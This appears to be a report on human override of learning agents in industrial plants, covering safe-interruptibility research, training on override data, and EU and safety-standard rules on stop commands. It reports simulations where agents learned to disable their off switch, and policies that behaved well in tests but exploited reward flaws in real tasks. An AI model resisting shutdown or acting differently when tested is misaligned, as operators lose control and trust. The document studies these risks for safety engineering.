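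In one of their simulations, a supervisor could stop an agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disabled its off switch. The Q-learning agent left the switch alone. Ordinary Sarsa and an evolution strategy, which tries out many policies and favours those with the highest total reward, both learned to disable it. A plant agent shouldn't be able to reach its off switch, but it could still learn to avoid the conditions in which operators use the switch.

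Ignoring overrides has a drawback, because the same algorithms also ignore other reasons why the executed action differs from the one the agent requested. In a second simulation, the agent could pick up a small reward that made many of its later moves random. Agents trained with Q-learning took the reward, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa or the evolution strategy avoided it. Similarly, an agent in a plant could move a valve so often that the valve wears out and stops following commands. If the program attributes results only to the valve's actual movements, the agent doesn't learn that its own commands caused the wear.

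### When the override is on a neighbouring agent

When several agents control one plant, overriding one can change what the others learn. In the gas plant described earlier, one agent sets the amine flow and another sets the steam. Low steam earns a reward of 1.0 when the amine flow is low, but only 0.4 when operators have overridden the first agent and raised the flow. High steam earns 0.8 either way. If operators raise the flow half the time, low steam appears to earn 0.7 on average, so the steam agent switches to high steam even though nobody has ever overridden that agent.

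*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) adapted the definition of safe interruptibility to agents that learn together. Such agents may never settle on a best policy, so its definition instead requires that each agent keep exploring and that what it learns from a given state and action not depend on how likely interruptions are.

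Q-learning agents meet this definition if each one observes what all the others did and learns a value for every combination of actions. The steam agent would then learn separate values for low steam with low amine flow and low steam with high amine flow. But the number of combinations grows quickly, so in practice many agents learn only from their own actions. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that such agents can fail. They propose telling every agent, after each step, whether any agent was interrupted, and deleting the interrupted steps from the training data. The steam agent would then learn the correct value of 1.0. They did not extend the proof to neural networks, which could overfit to the states that interruptions lead to.

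Deleting data is safe only if the decision to interrupt doesn't depend on how the deleted step turned out. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example where deletion biases the agent. The agent has two choices, worth 1/3 and 1/2 on average before discounting. The first sometimes leads to a state in which people always interrupt. If engineers delete every run that ended this way, the first choice looks worth 2/3 in the remaining runs, so the agent switches to it and people have to interrupt more often.

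If operators abort every batch that begins to overheat and engineers then delete the aborted batches, the training data will contain only batches that went well. It is better to delete only the period under manual control and keep the steps that led up to it. Even then, the log doesn't record what would have happened without the takeover, so engineers have to estimate that on a simulator or add a penalty to the reward.

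### Treating the override as a correction

Robotics researchers mostly do the opposite and train on human interventions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) traces the idea to DAgger, a method that asks an expert for the right action in situations the learner's own actions have led to. A later version of DAgger lets the supervisor decide when to take over. *Res-HIL* (2026) draws half of each training batch from demonstrations and corrections, so that the much larger amount of ordinary data doesn't outweigh the few corrections.

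In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. The supervisors tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and rarely after a single poor action. Their corrections were worse than both their demonstrations and the actions of a fully trained policy.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the agent a bonus for trying what the person did, without requiring it to copy the person. They keep the bonus from spreading to earlier steps so that the agent isn't rewarded for getting into the trouble that made the person step in. In tests on simulated and real robots, success rates were 10 to 50 percent higher than with other methods. But only one person supervised the main tests on a real arm, and none of the tasks resembled running a plant.

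A plant operator's takeover is often a poor model to copy. In the opening example, manual running earned 0.2, and an agent that imitated it would make the plant perform worse. The operator may have had a good reason to take over but then run the process badly. Gao and colleagues similarly distinguish, for robots, between withdrawing to prevent harm and demonstrating how to recover, which teach an agent different things.

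Learning from an override makes sense when the operator knew something about the agent's task that the agent didn't, and the result was good. When the reason lay outside the task, the agent should not learn from the override, as Orseau and Armstrong intended. If the override revealed a danger, engineers should account for it in the reward or in the limits on the agent's commands, so that the agent doesn't have to infer it from how often people step in.

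### Freezing, labelling and retesting

The simplest precaution is to freeze learning while a person has control. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) mentions this option for a robot with a stop button. On a plant, the freeze should continue until the effects of the manual commands have faded. At the Korean air-handling plant, the effects on temperature took hours to fade. Freezing doesn't correct the value of earlier steps, so it can't replace a suitable algorithm.

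The frozen period is still worth recording. Many agents use a learned model of how the plant responds, and an operator's unusual settings can provide data on conditions the agent would never have tried. Training that model requires the values that reached the equipment, while training the agent to imitate the operator requires the values the operator intended. These can differ, so the plant has to log both if the data will be used for both purposes. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes a robot hand that switches to human control gradually, over two seconds of blended commands, and records the person's own command for training instead of the blend.

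Engineers can't tell from a log of commands why someone took over, so the operator has to add a reason, preferably by choosing from a short list once the plant is steady. The reason determines what engineers do with the data.

| Reason for the override | Use in training |
|---|---|
| Maintenance or a drill | Leave out the manual period |
| Danger the agent missed | Keep the steps before the takeover; add a limit or a penalty |
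| A better setting | Use it as an example if the results confirm it |
| False sensor reading | Leave out everything since the reading went wrong, including the time before the takeover |
| Unknown | Leave out the manual period until someone has reviewed it |

Retraining produces a new policy, and the old policy's record isn't evidence that the new one is reliable. Engineers can replay the situations behind past overrides and compare the two versions' commands. If operators overrode a high setting because of overheating, the new agent should no longer request that setting under those conditions, but it should still request it if they overrode it because they were servicing a pump.

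A simulator test can miss an agent that behaves differently when tested. In another of Langlois and Everitt's simulations, a supervisor checked each policy in a simulated task before allowing it to act in the real one. In all 100 training runs, the evolution strategy produced a policy that behaved properly in the simulated task but exploited a flaw in the reward in the real task. A period in which the new agent only proposes commands for the real plant, as at ENEOS, would be a useful second test.

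The old version of the agent should remain available, as it does at ENEOS. *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model for Multi-Zone Variable-Air-Volume Control* (2026) tests a language model that controls ventilation in a simulated building. Training changes only a small add-on to the model, so engineers can restore the original by removing the add-on.

It is unclear how many plants follow any of these practices. Joo and Kim report no retraining at the Korean plant, and their live runs included no overrides to label. Instead, staff write the lesson from an incident into the plant description that the agents' language model receives with each task.

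Such an agent therefore learns nothing from an override until someone writes the lesson where the model will read it. For two past incidents, Joo and Kim removed the lesson from the description but left the original journal entry available through a search tool. Average scores fell from 0.89 to 0.64 on one incident and from 1.02 to 0.86 on the other, where 1 is roughly full marks. The models used the search tool in only 4 of 24 trials.

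## Rules and official guidance on human override

From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require certain AI systems to have a stop button or an equivalent. The Act would probably not cover most of the agents described so far, even if their plants were in Europe. It also does not specify what must control the plant after someone presses the button. Other laws, official guidance and engineering standards cover some of what the Act leaves out.

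A hypothetical European waterworks shows where they differ. An agent sets the rate at which a pump adds chlorine to drinking water, and the dashboard has a stop command. The waterworks has no tested fallback controller, so when the agent stops, the pump keeps its last rate. The dose in milligrams per litre is

$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{pump rate (grams an hour)}}{\text{water flow (cubic metres an hour)}}$$

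With a pump rate of 500 and a flow of 500, the dose is 1.0. Suppose it must stay between 0.6 and 2.0. If an operator stops the agent and the pump rate stays at 500, the dose rises to 2.5 when the flow falls to 200 at night and drops to 0.5 when the flow climbs to 1,000 in the morning. A simple fallback controller that kept the pump rate proportional to the flow would hold the dose at 1.0.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

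Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The consolidated text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists five things that people overseeing these systems must be able to do.

| Required ability | What it could mean at the waterworks |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it for anomalies | Operators know which flows the agent never met in training, and the dashboard shows the measured chlorine |
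| Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Training includes cases in which the agent's dose is wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | The dashboard shows the dose per litre beside the pump rate |
| Disregard, override or reverse its output | Operators can set the pump rate, and the agent cannot change it back |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The stop command works, and the result is safe |

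Article 14 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. It sets no time limit for a stop, no schedule for testing the stop and no requirement that the stop work when the dashboard fails. It does not mention a fallback controller.

The phrase "safe state" could refer to the agent alone or to the process it controls. The waterworks complies under the first reading, because the program halts and sends no more commands, but not under the second, because the chlorine dose drifts out of range. The second reading fits the Act better, since the purpose of oversight under Article 14 is to prevent risks to health and safety. The waterworks would therefore probably fail to comply, though no court has had to decide the point.

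Article 14 lets the agent's supplier either build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the user to put in place. The supplier therefore does not have to build the missing controller. It could state in the manual that the waterworks must install flow-proportional dosing before switching the agent on.

The Act also requires companies that use high-risk systems to give their overseers the necessary competence, training and authority. The ENEOS operators who phoned to ask whether they could switch off the agent seem to have doubted that they had that authority.

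Spain's AI supervisory agency is closer to the first reading of "safe state". Its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) calls for a mechanism that deactivates the AI system immediately. It leaves recovery of the underlying process to a separate business continuity plan. That may be enough for office software, but if the waterworks took two hours to restore proper dosing, badly treated water could already have reached people's homes. The guide's worked examples are an insulin pump and a system for awarding social aid, so it offers little help with a plant that has to keep running.

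For high-risk uses, AESIA generally recommends that a person approve each action, although it accepts that this is often impossible. If the waterworks' agent adjusted the pump every five minutes, operators would have to approve 288 changes a day. At 30 seconds each, that would take 2.4 hours, and operators would probably soon approve them without much thought. AESIA also suggests a more practical measure, a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs during tests and training so the company can see whether its staff notice. AESIA would keep this mode out of live operation, where it could cause a real error.

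### Which plants count as high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of where people use it or because it is part of a regulated product. The first category includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, and in critical digital infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, a system in the second category must be a regulated product or a safety component of one, and the product must require an assessment by an independent body.

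Both routes for plant agents therefore depend largely on the term "safety component", which the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

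The waterworks' agent is probably high-risk because a wrong dose could make people ill, even if its supplier sells it only as a way to save chlorine. The result for the plants in earlier sections would be different if they were in the EU.

| Agent | Listed area of use | Probable classification |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing at the waterworks | Water supply | High-risk |
| Energy-saving cooling in a data centre, as at Google | Critical digital infrastructure | Not high-risk unless a failure would endanger people; damage to servers is a doubtful case |
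| Distillation column, as at ENEOS Materials | None | Not high-risk by this route |
| Dry air for battery production, as at the Korean plant | None | Not high-risk by this route |

It is unclear how the rules apply to servers because the new definition includes danger to property, while the exception for optimisation systems mentions only health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives a clearer example, classifying an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as high-risk. In *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the law firm McCann FitzGerald describes the criteria in the Commission's draft guidelines as a narrow gateway.

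The list is based on public services rather than the severity of possible accidents. Chemical production is not a listed area, even though butadiene, the product of the ENEOS column, is highly flammable. Other European law on major industrial accidents would still apply to such a plant, but it does not contain Article 14's list of abilities.

Independent safeguards might also change an agent's classification. Suppose separate equipment at the waterworks blocked any dose outside the permitted range, whatever the agent commanded. The supplier could argue that the agent's failure endangers nobody and that Article 14 therefore does not apply. The new definition does not specify whether to judge a failure with or without the plant's other safeguards. If regulators accept the argument, engineers will have a legal as well as a technical reason to build such limits, but operators could lose their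 legal right to a stop command on the plants where suppliers rely most on automatic protection.

### Dates and older systems

The Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have applied from August 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
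| January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation's own requirements |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 14 for safety components of critical infrastructure |
| August 2, 2028 | Article 14 for most other regulated products; matching requirements for AI in machinery |
| August 2, 2030 | The high-risk requirements for older systems intended for public authorities |

The European Parliament and Council cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight, prEN 18229-1, was still in development when AESIA revised its guide in December 2025. Without such a standard, suppliers have no agreed test for a safe state.

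Systems already on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if a supplier sells one dosing agent in November 2027, it can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14. It is unclear when retraining an agent counts as a significant change. If the waterworks is a public authority, its agent must comply by August 2030 in any case.

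### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers equipment that has a drive system and at least one moving part. It covers the waterworks' dosing pump but not a reservoir or plain storage tank.

Manufacturers must design control systems so that a fault in the hardware or logic does not create a hazardous situation. If a machine has "self-evolving" behaviour, the control system must also keep it within its defined task and range of movement, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. If the agent kept training in service, it could revise how it chose the dose, but not a maximum pump rate that the manufacturer had set for safety. It is less clear whether "self-evolving" covers an agent that stopped learning before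 it entered service.

Under the regulation, an emergency stop must halt the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. It must stay in effect until someone deliberately releases it, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The emergency stop is a backup for other safeguards, and manufacturers may omit it where it would not reduce the risk.

The dashboard's stop command is not an emergency stop, because the pump keeps running. An emergency stop button on the pump itself could save a technician whose sleeve had caught in the drive, but pressing it would leave the town's water without chlorine. The button would probably satisfy the machinery rules even without a fallback controller, because it mainly protects people near the machine.

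A company that adds an agent to an existing machine may also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This can happen if the original manufacturer did not plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk that calls for further protective measures.

Until 2026, AI in machinery was due to fall under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Parliament and Council then moved machinery to a part of the AI Act under which Article 14 does not apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching health and safety requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028. From January 2027 until those requirements apply, AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a machine will be subject to the regulation's existing provisions.

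Some overlap remains after the change. The waterworks' agent is high-risk because it serves the water supply, so Article 14 would still apply to it directly from December 2027, even though it controls a machine.

### Guidance from nine cybersecurity and security agencies

The most specific official advice on taking a plant out of agent control comes from outside the AI Act. In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart (ASD's ACSC), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical processes. The guidance is voluntary.

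It recommends failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control. It also says that plants should set thresholds for leaving AI control, for example when the system's outputs are no longer accurate or safe enough. Staff should include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI system in their safety procedures and incident plans. The waterworks would not be following this advice if it had only a stop command. But it could comply without a fallback controller if a trained operator were ready to adjust the pump by hand whenever the flow changed.

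CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. Safety thresholds or readings from other sensors can trigger human involvement, so the agencies do not ask for approval of every command. At the waterworks, the agent might make changes of up to 10 percent alone but need approval for larger ones, or whenever two chlorine analysers gave conflicting readings. This would take far less of the operators' time than 288 approvals a day.

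The agencies are more sceptical of large language models, writing that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. A language model that adjusts a setpoint for efficiency could still be acceptable, as long as safety does not depend on its output.

For monitoring, the guidance recommends logging the AI system's inputs and outputs and giving the system its own identity, separate from users and other machines. It says staff should know how to check the AI system using other sensors or their own senses, and should keep the skills to run the equipment without it. It advises plants to seek contracts that let operators disable AI features and require suppliers to disclose signs that the AI could act wrongly.

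Some of the advice is better suited to AI that gives recommendations than to agents that control equipment. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant's network without giving outside systems lasting access to it, but a cloud agent that writes setpoints every five minutes has to send commands back into that network. The detailed example of monitoring is a maintenance system that can only read data, so it does not show how to return a running process to conventional control.

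The agencies state that "humans are responsible for functional safety", meaning the physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. They do not assign this responsibility to a particular person or company, but advise owners to agree on roles with the AI supplier, the equipment supplier and any contractor. Without such an agreement, the waterworks and the agent's supplier might each assume that the other had tested the fallback controller.

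### Functional-safety standards

IEC 61511 is the main international standard for protection systems in the process industries. Regulators often treat it as good practice, though it is not a law. For each safety function, engineers have to define the safe state of the process, how quickly the function must reach that state and how often they will test the function. "Safe state" therefore has a more concrete meaning here than in Article 14.

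The standard also covers safe states that are dangerous in combination. For example, three refinery units might each send gas to the same flare when they shut down. Shutting down one unit may be safe, but if all three shut down at once, the flare may not be able to burn the gas safely. Engineers have to identify such combinations before they decide what a stop should do.

These requirements apply to a dashboard's stop command only if the plant relies on it to reduce a specified risk. If it does, the command must meet the same kind of testing and independence requirements as other safeguards. The standard separately calls for a manual way to operate the protection system's final devices, such as shutdown valves, without going through the system's logic, unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise.

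The waterworks could meet IEC 61511 without a fallback controller by using a separate analyser to close the outlet whenever the chlorine left its permitted range. This would protect people from badly treated water, but the town would lose its supply once the reservoirs were empty.

Standards for AI in safety systems are newer and less settled. AESIA's reference list includes two from 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers functional safety and AI, and ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers the controllability of AI systems, including the transfer of control. TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have been working on a more detailed specification, TS 22440.

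TR 5469 distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that affects one indirectly and from AI that is separated well enough to have no effect. An agent can fall into the middle group even if it has no connection to the protection system. Suppose the protection system fails one time in 100 when the plant needs it. Under conventional control, the plant needs it once in ten years, so the expected accident rate is

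$$0.1\times0.01=0.001\text{ per year}$$

If an agent runs the process closer to its limits and the plant needs the protection system once a year, the rate rises tenfold, to 0.01. This happens even though the protection system is as reliable as before and the agent has never sent it a command. An engineer who checked only whether the agent and the protection system were separate would miss the increase.

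### When stopping is hazardous

If the law requires a stop command, an inspector can check that it exists, and operators can use it without first diagnosing the fault. The requirement also prevents a supplier from selling an agent that only the supplier can switch off. The consultancy Gartner called for a "safe override mode" in February 2026, but it based its argument on a forecast, not on evidence from plants.

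Some processes are dangerous to stop. The reactor at Three Mile Island, for example, still needed cooling after it shut down. A waterworks likewise has to keep adding chlorine for as long as it supplies water. CISA and ASD's ACSC recognise the problem when they recommend that AI systems "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations".

Rules that distinguish between stopping the agent and stopping the process would resolve much of the disagreement. Operators can stop an agent at almost any time if another controller or a prepared person is ready to take over. Whether they can also stop the process depends on the plant and its current condition. For example, if the waterworks' agent stops while the pump is adding 500 grams an hour, and the flow then rises to 1,000 cubic metres an hour, four designs of the stop command would have different results.

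| Effect of the stop command | Result |
|---|---|
| The agent stops and the pump keeps its rate | 0.5 milligrams per litre, which is too little |
| The agent and the pump both stop | No chlorine in the water |
| The agent stops and the outlet closes | No badly treated water, but eventually no supply |
| The agent stops and flow-proportional dosing starts | 1.0 milligram per litre, the intended dose |

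An inspector who pressed the button and checked only the agent's status on the dashboard would see the same thing in all four cases. To tell the cases apart, the inspector would have to change the flow after the stop and measure the chlorine.
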